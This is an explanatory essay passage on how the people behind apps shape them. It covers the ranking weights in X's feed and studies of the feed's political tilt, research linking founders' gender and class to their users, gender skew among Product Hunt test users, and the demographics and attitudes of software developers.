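The 2023 formula treated the three milder kinds of rejection as a single action. Comparisons between the columns are rough, because a different model now makes the predictions and a weight matters only in combination with a probability. With the December weights, a 1 per cent chance that a user will press "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.557 points, which cancels the gain from a 79 per cent chance of a like.

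A mute lowers a post's score almost twice as much as a block, although blocking someone is the more drastic step, so these weights don't seem to rank wrongs by how serious they are. Perhaps X tuned the weights in tests, or perhaps people block an author for reasons that have little to do with the post in front of them.

According to Mick, the "not interested" penalty was −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10 per cent, and the last is 5 per cent. An optimisation procedure would be unlikely to move in such round steps. Someone seems to be adjusting the value by hand, possibly after checking test results at each setting.

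The relative weight of a like has also changed. In August, copying a link counted as much as 40 likes, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. By December, it counted as much as about 28.

Staff have also put some judgments back into the system since January. In July Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a boost for "mutuals", people who follow each other. Bier said that this information had been "missing from the algo", so that replies felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). Staff disliked an effect of the system and chose a signal to correct it, much as engineers did when they built features by hand. Someone must also have thought the viewer's gender worth guessing, because the released code contains a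 step that does so and attaches a confidence score, as *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes.

Other rules in Mick's account are plainly choices about how people should behave. Posts that X has labelled as insulting people never reach the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author. X also labels posts that fish for replies and says it gives them no credit for the replies they are likely to attract, although one switch for this rule is missing from the public code. Another rule, which X has written but not turned on, would apply a 70 per cent cut to strangers' posts that attract more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or unusually many link clicks. X calls what this rule detects "negativity". People do repost things in anger without liking them, but they also repost flood warnings, and the rule would treat both alike.

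None of this proves that X runs the code it publishes. In July Musk promised to release the whole codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until they do, outsiders can check the rules for consistency but can't rule out a private adjustment like the one Platformer reported. X does let people who post regularly download a file showing which labels it has applied to their account and posts. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product, told TechCrunch that X would also consider code changes suggested by the public, although X would still decide which ones to accept.

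### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X to test whether its feed changes people's minds, which can't be learned from code. Their paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), reports the results. Working without the company's help, they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each one to the For You feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for a second survey, and 4,965 returned.

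About three-quarters of the participants had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. The table shows the averages at the end of the study.

| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
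| Republican issues among policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side.

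The estimates are imprecise because only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be small. The researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index to guard against picking out lucky results. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (p = 0.004).

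To find out why the effect went in only one direction, the researchers compared the posts in the two feeds. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and a language model classified more than half a million posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed, while the shares of liberal posts were closer, at 33.0 and 32.0 per cent. News organisations accounted for 11.3 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed, and political activists for 27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent.

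People who had the algorithm turned on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. As a result, their chronological feeds came to contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still follows many of the accounts it introduced. The table fits this explanation, since after seven weeks people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along.

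It may also explain why an earlier experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 election, found no political effect from turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. But people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may differ from default users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control.

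The algorithm seems to have persuaded mostly Republicans and independents. Democrats barely changed their views, although it raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. So the algorithm probably moved people who were already open to conservative arguments.

### The same tilt under the previous owners

The feed already leaned right before Musk bought Twitter, which weakens the experiment as evidence that his company pushed his politics. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it left a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter employees, used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022) to compare how far the two feeds spread posts by elected politicians in seven countries during 2020.

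In six of the seven countries, all but Germany, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. It also amplified right-leaning American news sources more than left-leaning ones. The study did not find that the algorithm favoured the political extremes over the centre. Twitter published the results in October 2021, a year before the sale, and admitted that it didn't know the cause.

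The two studies can't show whether the tilt grew under Musk, because their results aren't directly comparable. Huszár's group measured the reach of politicians, while Gauthier and colleagues measured the share of all conservative posts in the feeds of American volunteers.

In a third study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues examined whether users wanted what the algorithm gave them. In February 2023, they collected posts from both feeds of about 800 American users and asked them whether each post was angry, whether it attacked the other political side, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

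Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other side, and users said such posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked for them. These results show a gap between implicit signals and explicit preferences in a working feed. The formula used that spring gave a reply the same weight as 27 likes, even if the reply was angry.

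Milli's group then reordered the same posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but showed users more posts that agreed with their own views. Anyone who ranks by stated preferences has to decide whether the first effect is worth the second. Later experiments have reordered X feeds by other values.

Musk has made a similar criticism of his own product. He has said that X should maximise "unregretted" time, meaning time users are glad to have spent, and in January 2025 he complained that negative posts were increasing total time but not unregretted time. The problem seems to have continued. A study published in August 2026 found that the algorithm favours ragebait, posts designed to provoke, and that this affects Democrats more (reported in Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

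### Owner, staff or objective

The politics of Twitter's staff are the weakest explanation for the feed's tilt to the right. Jack Dorsey, who ran the company until 2021, said in 2018 that its own bias was more left-leaning. If employees had built their views into the ranking, the feed should have amplified the left in 2020, but the study did not find this in any country. Most of those employees were gone by the summer of 2023, and the feed still leaned right.

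Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes that many conservatives felt Twitter restricted their reach under Dorsey. A comparison between ranked and chronological feeds can't show whether the old staff suspended accounts unfairly, because a suspended account disappears from both.

The tilt appeared years before Musk took over in October 2022. If his politics were the cause, it should have appeared after that date and changed with his opinions. An owner can still add to an existing tilt, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results depend on the owner's preferences and on the period. They ran their experiment a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so it does not cover the months when his politics were most likely to affect the feed.

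Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) did examine those months, in *A Computational Analysis of Potential Algorithmic Bias*. They found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent, and reposts by 238 per cent, after 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. They suspected a change to the algorithm. However, a gunman shot Trump that same day, and the endorsement was major news, so people had good reasons to look at Musk's posts whether or not anyone adjusted the ranking. Platformer's report about the multiplier is stronger evidence of Musk's influence, but it concerned how many people saw his posts, not whether X favoured his party.

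Ranking posts for engagement explains more of the findings than an owner's wish to help the right. It would produce a similar tilt under different owners if right-wing posts draw more reactions, and it would produce the anger in Milli's audit and the far higher number of likes in the algorithmic feed. It can also explain why the algorithm promoted both liberal and conservative activists, by about 3 percentage points each, and showed less from news outlets on both sides. An owner who wanted only to help the right would have had little reason to promote liberal activists. Musk's hostility to the press could explain the drop in news, but so could the tendency of news posts to send readers to other sites.

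The weakness of this explanation is that it could also account for a left-leaning feed, since someone could then say that left-wing posts were more engaging. It needs separate evidence that conservative posts attracted more reactions from the same readers, and a reason why Germany was different. As the explanation requires, the published formula contains no term for a party or an opinion, but a private adjustment wouldn't appear there.

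Even if nobody chose the feed's tilt to the right, people chose to reward engagement, and from October 2021 Twitter's management knew that the right had gained from it. Keeping the formula was then a decision with a foreseeable political effect. Dorsey, his successor Parag Agrawal and Musk had different politics, but all three left the tilt in place. Their need to keep people using the site explains this better than the idea that the feed expresses its makers' opinions.

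If, as Coleman claims, anyone can now run X's ranker outside the company, a researcher could test it more precisely by giving it pairs of posts that differ only in which party they praise, attributing them to comparable authors, and checking whether the predicted reactions differ for the same user. A difference would show how the tilt arises, but it might not settle who was responsible, because an owner can shift the feed without editing the model's weights. Phoenix learns from the people who use X, and Musk has influenced who they are by restoring suspended accounts, including Trump's, and by driving some left-leaning users away.

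## Who founds apps and who uses them

X's new owner took over an app that already had a purpose and an audience. Founders have to choose a purpose and find an audience, and the statistical link between makers' backgrounds and their products is strongest at this stage. *Social push and the direction of innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025), accepted by the American Economic Review, found that innovators in the United States and Finland tend to create products bought by people like themselves in gender, age and social class. The economists call this homophily. Apple's Health app, which at first had no place to record periods, would fit the pattern, although the economists studied who uses or buys products rather than individual features.

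### Matching founders with users

*Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023), an earlier and fuller version of the article, explains where the data on apps came from. The market-research company Nielsen tracked which apps a representative panel of about 10,000 Americans used each month from April 2017 to June 2019. The economists looked up the company behind each app in Crunchbase, a database that lists startups funded by venture capitalists (investors who buy stakes in young companies) and records the founders' gender. They matched 3,380 apps to 1,679 startups, only 14 per cent of which had a woman among their founders.

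On the average app, women accounted for 54 per cent of the time spent. Their share was 9.2 percentage points higher if all the founders were women than if all were men (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 3 to 16 points). The difference was still 8.2 points among apps in the same category, so it doesn't arise just because men start more games, say, and women more photography apps.

The economists made similar comparisons for whole industries and for packaged goods, such as groceries, where they used barcode data on what tens of thousands of households bought.

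| Makers compared | Products | Difference in who uses or buys them |
|---|---|---|
| All-female and all-male founders | 3,380 apps | Women's share of time 9.2 points higher |
| All-female and all-male investors | The same apps | Women's share of time 16 points higher |
| All-female and all-male founders | 4,058 packaged goods | Share of sales to households headed by women 4.7 points higher |
| Founders ten years apart in age | The same goods | Older founder's buyers 1.35 years older |
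| Founders from the richest and poorest fifths of families | US industries | Share of sales to high-income households 4.15% (not points) higher |

The age difference is small for anyone worried about people in their twenties designing for everybody. By this estimate, a 28-year-old founder's customers are on average only 2.7 years younger than a 48-year-old's. That figure is for packaged goods, because the app data didn't include founders' ages. The American income figure comes from only a few hundred entrepreneurs, but Finnish tax records covering about 99,000 give a similar figure of 3.85 per cent. Both figures describe the founders' parents, so they don't show whether a founder who has since become rich loses touch with poorer customers.

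Apps are used more in their founders' home states, which is the finding closest to the complaint about California. The share of an app's use that came from the founder's home state was 8.6 percentage points higher than the share from other states, a large gap given that an average state accounts for about 2 per cent. But people near a founder may hear about the app first, and some apps work only locally, so the pattern could arise without any difference in taste. Part of the gender pattern could have a similar cause, since a woman who recruits her first users among her friends may end up with more female users than a man who built the same app.

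Most of the gender difference comes from specialised apps, those with more than 90 per cent or less than 10 per cent female use. The difference is in women's share of an app's use, which can be higher because more women use the app or because fewer men do. When Einiö and colleagues looked instead at how much women used each app, women again used apps with female founders more, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

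Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one sample. It holds when the most-used apps are given more weight and, in packaged goods, after adjusting for price. Women's share of American patent inventors rose from 5 to 13 per cent between 1984 and 2014, yet women were still more likely than men to work in industries that sell to women, and by the same margin. If the pattern existed only because the few early women inventors were unusual, it should have faded as more women joined them.

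In the packaged-goods data, founders may also matter more than inventors. The difference was 4.7 points for founders and 2.7 for the inventors named on a company's patents, perhaps because founders set the direction and inventors carry it out. The margins of error overlap, though, and testing what employees contribute requires something like an experiment on programmers.

### What the growth model adds

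Einiö and colleagues built a model to estimate how much women lose across the whole economy when men found most apps, because the 9-point difference in who uses an app doesn't measure that loss. The model has two kinds of product, one that men like somewhat more and one that women like somewhat more. Anyone could in principle invent new products, but only people who have been exposed to innovation as a career consider it. In the model, that group includes all men and about 11 per cent of women. They mostly learn about the products their own gender prefers.

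Every product has the same price, so women don't pay more at the till. Their cost of living is higher in the sense that they have fewer products that suit them, and must spend more to be equally satisfied. The size of the gap depends on the number of products of each kind and on ε, which measures how readily people accept one product in place of another:

$$\frac{\text{women's cost of living}}{\text{men's cost of living}} = \left(\frac{\text{products of the kind men prefer}}{\text{products of the kind women prefer}}\right)^{0.24/(\varepsilon - 1)}$$

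The 0.24 is the difference between men's and women's spending patterns. In the model, women's cost of living is 18.7 per cent higher than men's when ε is 1.9, the value the economists prefer. This gap corresponds to about 1.9 times as many products of the kind men prefer as of the kind women prefer. If all women were exposed to innovation careers, the gap would fall to 0.5 per cent. Economic growth would also rise from 2 to 3.44 per cent a year, because talented women would replace less productive male inventors.

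These figures are much less certain than those from the survey of app users. With the same 1.9 to 1 ratio of products, the gap is about 11 per cent if ε is 2.5 and 57 per cent if ε is 1.34. In another version, where the most talented women always become inventors despite lower pay, it is only 4.4 per cent. The model is useful mainly for showing how a modest similarity between makers and users can add up when one group makes nearly everything. It assumes that social contact steers inventors towards some products, so it can't be evidence that this happens.

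### Classmates in Finland

The evidence for that comes from a separate paper, *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025), which examines whether a student's peers affect the kind of business the student later starts. Students choose their courses, so a man on a mostly female course may already differ from other men. The economists therefore compared successive year groups on the same course at the same institution, where the mix of students varies somewhat by chance.

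In the earlier, 2023 version of the main paper, this analysis covered 51,186 Finns who became entrepreneurs. Differences in the gender make-up of year groups were unrelated to the kinds of business that students' earlier circumstances predicted, as expected if the variation was random. Men who had studied with more women later started businesses in industries that sold more to women. A 34-percentage-point increase in the female share of a man's classmates, a typical difference between entrepreneurs in the sample, raised the female share of sales in the industry he chose by 0.64 percentage points. The make-up of the class had no clear effect for women.

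Class background had a similar effect. Entrepreneurs from richer families were more likely to go into industries that sell necessities if their classmates came from poorer families. Having richer classmates didn't change which industries entrepreneurs from poorer families chose, perhaps because they already knew plenty about richer people's tastes.

Classmates could account for about a quarter of the difference between the industries of male and female entrepreneurs. Women made up 74 per cent of the classmates of female entrepreneurs and 31 per cent of those of male entrepreneurs, a difference of 43 points. Multiplying 0.43 by the estimated effect on men, 1.87 points, gives 0.80 points, out of a total difference between industries of 3.02 points. This calculation stretches the evidence, because the chance variation between year groups was typically only about 7 points, or one man replaced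 by a woman in a class of 15. The other three-quarters could come from families, friends and earlier experience, or from causes unrelated to social contact.

The economists conclude that these effects don't depend on financial incentives. If female classmates had alerted men to a profitable market that others had missed, the men should have earned more. Instead, their incomes seem to have fallen slightly, by about €975 a year for the same 34-point increase, though this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Income is an imperfect test, because people can enter a market expecting profits and not make them. Still, the finding weakens the idea that founders simply choose the most profitable markets.

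### Nine in ten test users are men

Products also depend on the people who try them first. *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments* (Cao, Koning and Nanda, 2021) studied Product Hunt, a website where startups launch new digital products and users vote for their favourites. About 20 products a day appear on its homepage. The users are mostly people who work in technology, such as engineers, product managers and investors, and about 90 per cent of visitors are men.

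The researchers followed 5,742 startups that launched there between October 2016 and October 2018. To find out whom each product was for, they used software to compare the words in its description with pairs such as "she" and "he". Clue, a period-tracking app, scored as strongly female-focused, and a bib for catching beard clippings as strongly male-focused. The method relies on word associations in ordinary text, including stereotypes, and it rated an app for finding tasty dishes as leaning female. But its ratings did predict voting on the site, where men were about 25 per cent less likely to vote for the quarter of products rated most female-focused.

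In the six months before launch, visits to the websites of the female-focused quarter of products grew much like visits to the rest. In the year after launch, the researchers estimate, they were about 45 per cent lower than for gender-neutral products. The researchers seem to have treated differences in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only when the differences are small, so the true figure is probably nearer 36 per cent, still a large gap. Female-focused products were also 5 percentage points less likely to have any active users.

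All-male teams saw a gap at least as large when they launched products for women, so the founders' gender can't be the whole explanation. But products for women might have done worse for reasons unrelated to who was on the site. To test this, Cao and colleagues used Product Hunt's daily email newsletter, which mostly features older products. On days when it featured a product aimed at women, such as a birth-control service, more women visited the site and voted for the new products aimed at them. The newsletter went out after nearly all of the day's launches, so founders couldn't time their launches around it.

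The researchers scored each newsletter from 0 to 1 by its most female-focused product. For a new product one standard deviation more female-focused than average, the estimated difference in later visits, in logarithms, was:

$$\text{difference} = -0.88 + 1.28 \times \text{newsletter score}$$

At a score of 0, visits are about 59 per cent lower. The difference disappears at a score of roughly 0.7. Above that, the formula predicts an advantage, but the estimates are too noisy to rely on. Products aimed at men did about as well whatever the newsletter featured. This is good evidence that the audience on a single day affected a startup's growth a year later, though it comes from one website.

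Suppose a founder makes an app for women that 40 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men would use. If 100 people try it and 90 of them are men, on average only 13 will like it (9 men and 4 women), so the app looks like a failure even though it appeals to two in five of its intended customers. If she knows about the problem and ignores the men, she has only ten women left to learn from, and the standard error of her estimate is about 15 points, compared with about 5 if 100 women had tried it. Cao and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why knowing about the bias may not be enough to correct it. Teams that had been more active on Product Hunt, and so had more chance to notice who used the site, suffered just as much.

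A more diverse set of founders would therefore solve only part of the problem. Women who build apps for women may still launch them to a mostly male audience, see little interest and give up.

### Investors and market size

Investors could produce some of these patterns by themselves. In the app data, investors' gender was associated with a larger difference in users' gender than founders' gender was. Controlling for it left the founders' 9.2-point difference unchanged, so female founders' apps don't attract more women merely because female investors back them. But every startup in the sample had raised venture capital. If male investors trust women to build apps for women but doubt them when they propose anything else, female founders with other ideas are missing from the data, and the sample overstates how much female founders focus on female users.

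The Product Hunt results suggest that investors also follow the crowd. Startups with female-focused products were less likely to raise money in the years after launch, but the disadvantage was smaller when more women were on the site on launch day. A fixed dislike of such products among investors would not explain why the disadvantage varied with who was on the site that day. Only 3.4 per cent of the startups raised money after launching, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

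Market size is a weaker explanation for the gender gap. Women accounted for slightly more than half of the use of the average app, so they are not a small market. Products aimed at men on Product Hunt also missed out on about half of their possible customers, yet they grew as fast as gender-neutral ones. Women's lower pay makes them a somewhat less profitable market, but this accounts for only 0.5 points of the 18.7 per cent gap in the growth model.

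It matters more for class. In the same model, the cost of living is 14.25 per cent higher for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth. The gap would still be 4.51 per cent if both groups had equal access to innovation careers, because rich people spend so much more, which would give even founders from poor families good commercial reasons to build for the rich.

### From what gets built to what gets rewarded

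These studies are the best support so far for the claim that other makers would have chosen differently. Founders of venture-backed apps in the same category face similar commercial pressure, yet men and women still end up with different users. But this evidence concerns what founders build and for whom. None of the studies recorded whether an app used streaks, how often it sent notifications or what its ranking formula counted. For example, a woman might found a fitness app because existing ones ignored pregnancy, but still reward users for walking 10,000 steps a day, as other apps do.

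A larger share of women's time also doesn't mean that an app serves women better. Nielsen recorded only time, and in the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, people can spend more time on an app and get less out of it. Most of the gender difference comes from specialised apps, whereas Facebook, TikTok and X have many male and female users and rank posts for all of them.

Researchers would have to compare apps of the same type, size and business model to find out whether founders' backgrounds affect rewards. They could record what each app counts, which notifications are on by default and whether users can rest without losing a streak, then check whether these features vary with who founded the app. Cao and colleagues could not observe whether founders changed their products after a poor launch, so even the effect of a mostly male audience on an app's design is unknown.

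The problem of unrepresentative test users probably extends to rewards, because companies run A/B tests on the people who already use their apps. Suppose a daily streak makes people with regular hours 2 per cent more likely to return and shift workers 10 per cent less likely. If nine in ten current users have regular hours, the test shows an average gain of 0.8 per cent (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10), and the company keeps the streak. If half were shift workers, the test would show a loss of 4 per cent. A design team of nurses who all work shifts would get the same 0.8 per cent from the first test, and would have to break the result down by working hours to see that the streak was driving away people like themselves.

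## Programmers, data and executives: who shapes the product inside a company

Founders choose what an app is for, but in a large company many other people help decide what it rewards. Programmers build the models that predict clicks and comments, product managers propose features, and executives approve the metrics the company uses to judge the models and features.

### Who writes the software

In 2013 Tristan Harris described the designers at Google, Apple and Facebook as mostly white men aged 25 to 35. The closest national figures for comparison are the 2025 averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

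| Occupation | Number | Women | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic (any race) | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 20.3% | 51.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 38.6 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 69,000 | 57.0% | 81.7% | 12.2% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 37.1 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 646,000 | 25.1% | 72.9% | 20.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 46.4 |
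| Chief executives, all industries | 1,802,000 | 33.0% | 85.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 51.6 |

Four in five developers are men, so that part of Harris's description holds nationally. But barely half are white and about two in five are Asian. Only 36 per cent are between 25 and 34, and the median age of developers is three and a half years below that of all US workers. A team building a feed in San Francisco may well be younger, because these figures include people who write software for banks and factories. Software publishers employ about 10 per cent of developers, according to BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

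Most people with the job title "interface designer" are women, though the estimate is rough because few people hold that title. They probably have more say over how a screen looks than over how much a comment counts in ranking posts. Product managers often have a say in that weighting, but the statistics don't list them separately.

The evidence supports the critics more strongly on pay. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025 ($164,550 at software publishers), about 2.7 times the $50,980 that the median US worker earned. *The Numbers Don't Add Up* (2026), a fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, puts the median weekly earnings of women developers working full time at $2,383. That was 5.5 per cent less than the median for men in the same job but 80 per cent more than the median for men across all jobs. Hiring more women as programmers would therefore make a company's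 staff more like its users in sex, but hardly more like them in income.

### What companies no longer report

National figures can't show who works at a particular company, and that information is getting harder to find. Google, Meta and Microsoft have stopped publishing workforce diversity figures, according to Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens* (2025). Microsoft is replacing its annual report with stories and videos, though ESG Dive noted that the 2024 edition was still online. HR Brew (2025) reported that dozens of other companies had cut back their diversity programmes, deleted old reports or dissolved whole teams.

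Google's parent company, Alphabet, also stopped telling investors that it wants a workforce "representative of the users" it serves, a goal that bears directly on the critics' complaint. Fortune (2025) found that the line, which had appeared in earlier annual reports, was missing from the one filed in February 2025. Its removal doesn't by itself change who works at Alphabet.

Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to tell the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year how many men and women, and how many people of each race and ethnicity, they employ in ten broad job categories. In December the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). It has argued that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law and that collecting it may even promote discrimination (Greene, 2026,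 *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

This is a limited loss for anyone auditing a feed, because the form could show that a company had few women in senior jobs but not who had approved a ranking formula.

### Four hundred engineers and one maths test

Workforce figures matter to the argument only if different programmers would write different software. Cowgill and colleagues tested this in a field experiment reported in 2020, before AI assistants could do much of the programming. They recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were on a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded, competitive assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Almost a third of the bootcamp participants had already worked as software engineers at well-known companies.

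Every engineer had to write an algorithm that predicts a person's maths score from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each algorithm then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew from an international survey of adults' skills, for a total of about 8.2 million predictions. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Group | Data for training the algorithm | Help |
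|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting for such samples |

The researchers also varied the rewards for good performance within each group. To measure bias, they compared the algorithms' predictions with the real scores and tested the algorithms on pairs of people who were identical except for their gender.

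The biased sample contained too many people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and half of each sex score 300 points and the other half 200. Men and women both average 250. Now remove half of the low-scoring men and half of the high-scoring women. The remaining men average 267 and the remaining women 233. An algorithm trained on the people who remain will rate men 33 points higher on average, even if its programmer is competent and has no prejudice.

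In the experiment, too, biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Better data helped partly because engineers with the representative sample worked more hours and responded more strongly to the performance rewards. This extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit. Something similar may happen with feeds, although the experiment didn't test them. Companies have vast amounts of data on clicks but very little on whether people were glad they clicked, so engineers may work harder at predicting clicks, where an extra hour improves their predictions more.

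The other remedies helped less. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

### Why a mixed team can still do better

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of ethnic minorities wrote less biased code. They also found none for engineers who showed little bias on a test of how strongly people associate gender with careers. The sample provides some evidence about women, who made up 29 per cent of the engineers, but very little about Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5 per cent, or some 20 people.

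But the engineers' mistakes followed a pattern. Two men were more likely to make the same errors as each other than a man and a woman were. This matters when a team averages its members' predictions. If two programmers' errors have the same typical size *s* and a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average is:

$$s \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

Suppose two people's estimates are each typically wrong by 10 points. Averaging them reduces the typical error to 8.7 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 7.1 points if their errors are uncorrelated. A man and a woman whose errors are less correlated can therefore be more accurate together than two men, even if the woman is no more accurate and no less biased than either man.

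Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. In the invented example above, both members of the pair would overestimate men's scores by 17 points because of the data, and so would their average. Their independent errors can partly cancel out, but only if the manager combines their models instead of picking one.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about whose values an app encodes. Predicting a maths score is like predicting whether someone will comment on a post. Deciding how much weight to give that comment is a different task, so the results are weak evidence of how engineers would do it.

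The researchers also chose the data for the engineers. In a company, someone has to decide what data to collect, and a person's background may matter more in that decision than in building the model. A woman given Apple's first list of health measures might not have built a better model than a man, but she might have asked why periods were missing. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

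### What developers say about their bosses

Programmers can also report who makes the decisions above them. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) describe a smartphone survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area, which a polling firm ran for them in mid-2024. The sample is close to critics' picture of a technologist. About 78 per cent were men, and the median age was around 30. About 52 per cent called themselves left-leaning or liberal, 22 per cent centrist and 14 per cent conservative, and the rest didn't answer.

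In the survey, 81 per cent of respondents said the personal beliefs and values of the chief executive or founder influence the design or features of the company's products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The figure was 85 per cent in companies with more than 1,000 employees and 78 per cent in small startups. It was 79 per cent among liberals and 74 per cent among conservatives.

This is some of the best evidence that programmers see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes, but it is evidence only of what they believe. An engineer at a company of 50,000 rarely watches the chief executive choose a feature, and may infer the executive's influence from speeches or the news. Developers who feel uneasy about a product also have a reason to hold their superiors responsible. The question is also too broad to separate kinds of belief. An executive's conviction that daily use is the best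 measure of a product's worth is a personal belief that shapes the product, although shareholders may hold it too.

Seventy-eight per cent of the developers agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as fair elections, and about half of those saw such effects in their own company's products. More than half of all the developers regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on at their current company. Most felt that their companies dealt with social harm only after it became public.

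Miklian and Hoelscher conclude that many developers have felt pressure to act against their values, but they give no figure for how many. Asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could also be used for surveillance, 74 per cent of developers said they would still build it. The other 26 per cent said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone. People often misjudge what they would do, and here they are more likely to overstate their courage than understate it, so actual refusals may be rarer.

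Employees of social media and advertising technology companies were the most willing to comply. Among social media staff, more than half would build the feature without significant objection, and nearly 90 per cent reported seeing political or ideological bias "injected" into algorithms or content at their company. The second figure doesn't show who injected the bias or in which direction, because a conservative who thinks moderators suppress right-wing posts and a liberal who thinks the owner promotes them would both have reported bias.

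The study has weaknesses that Miklian and Hoelscher partly acknowledge. Its sample isn't random, and some people may have given answers that made them look good. The paper also says the sample had two men for every woman, which doesn't match its own figure of 78 per cent men. Small differences between groups therefore deserve little trust. Developers at small startups were far more likely than those at large companies to say their product was doing society more harm than good (38 against 11 per cent), but only about 63 people in the sample worked at such startups.

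Men and women in the survey gave much the same answers, which led Miklian and Hoelscher to suggest that tech workers may share a core set of beliefs whatever their sex or politics. If so, critics who worry about a narrow outlook could be right even about a workforce that was half female. The survey can't establish that, though, because it covered only people in the industry.

### Family apps and the price of good intentions

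A company without a domineering chief executive still has to make money. Ekambaranathan, Zhao and Van Kleek (2020), in *Understanding Value and Design Choices Made by Android Family App Developers*, interviewed 20 developers of apps for children and families about their values and how these affected their designs. Such apps often collect data about children or use persuasive features to keep them playing.

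The children's app developers who were interviewed held values mostly in line with what was good for their users. They made compromises because they faced market pressure, had few other ways to earn money, and relied on biased design guidelines. The finding about their values deserves somewhat less weight, since few people would tell an interviewer that they don't care about children. Their complaint about money is easier to believe because an outsider can check how else a free children's app might earn money.

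A developer who values privacy may still put a tracker in one of these apps because they have found no affordable substitute for advertising, so the tracker alone doesn't show that they didn't care about privacy. The people who write the guidelines that thousands of small developers follow are also designers of these apps, though less visible ones.

### The same questions for experts and the public

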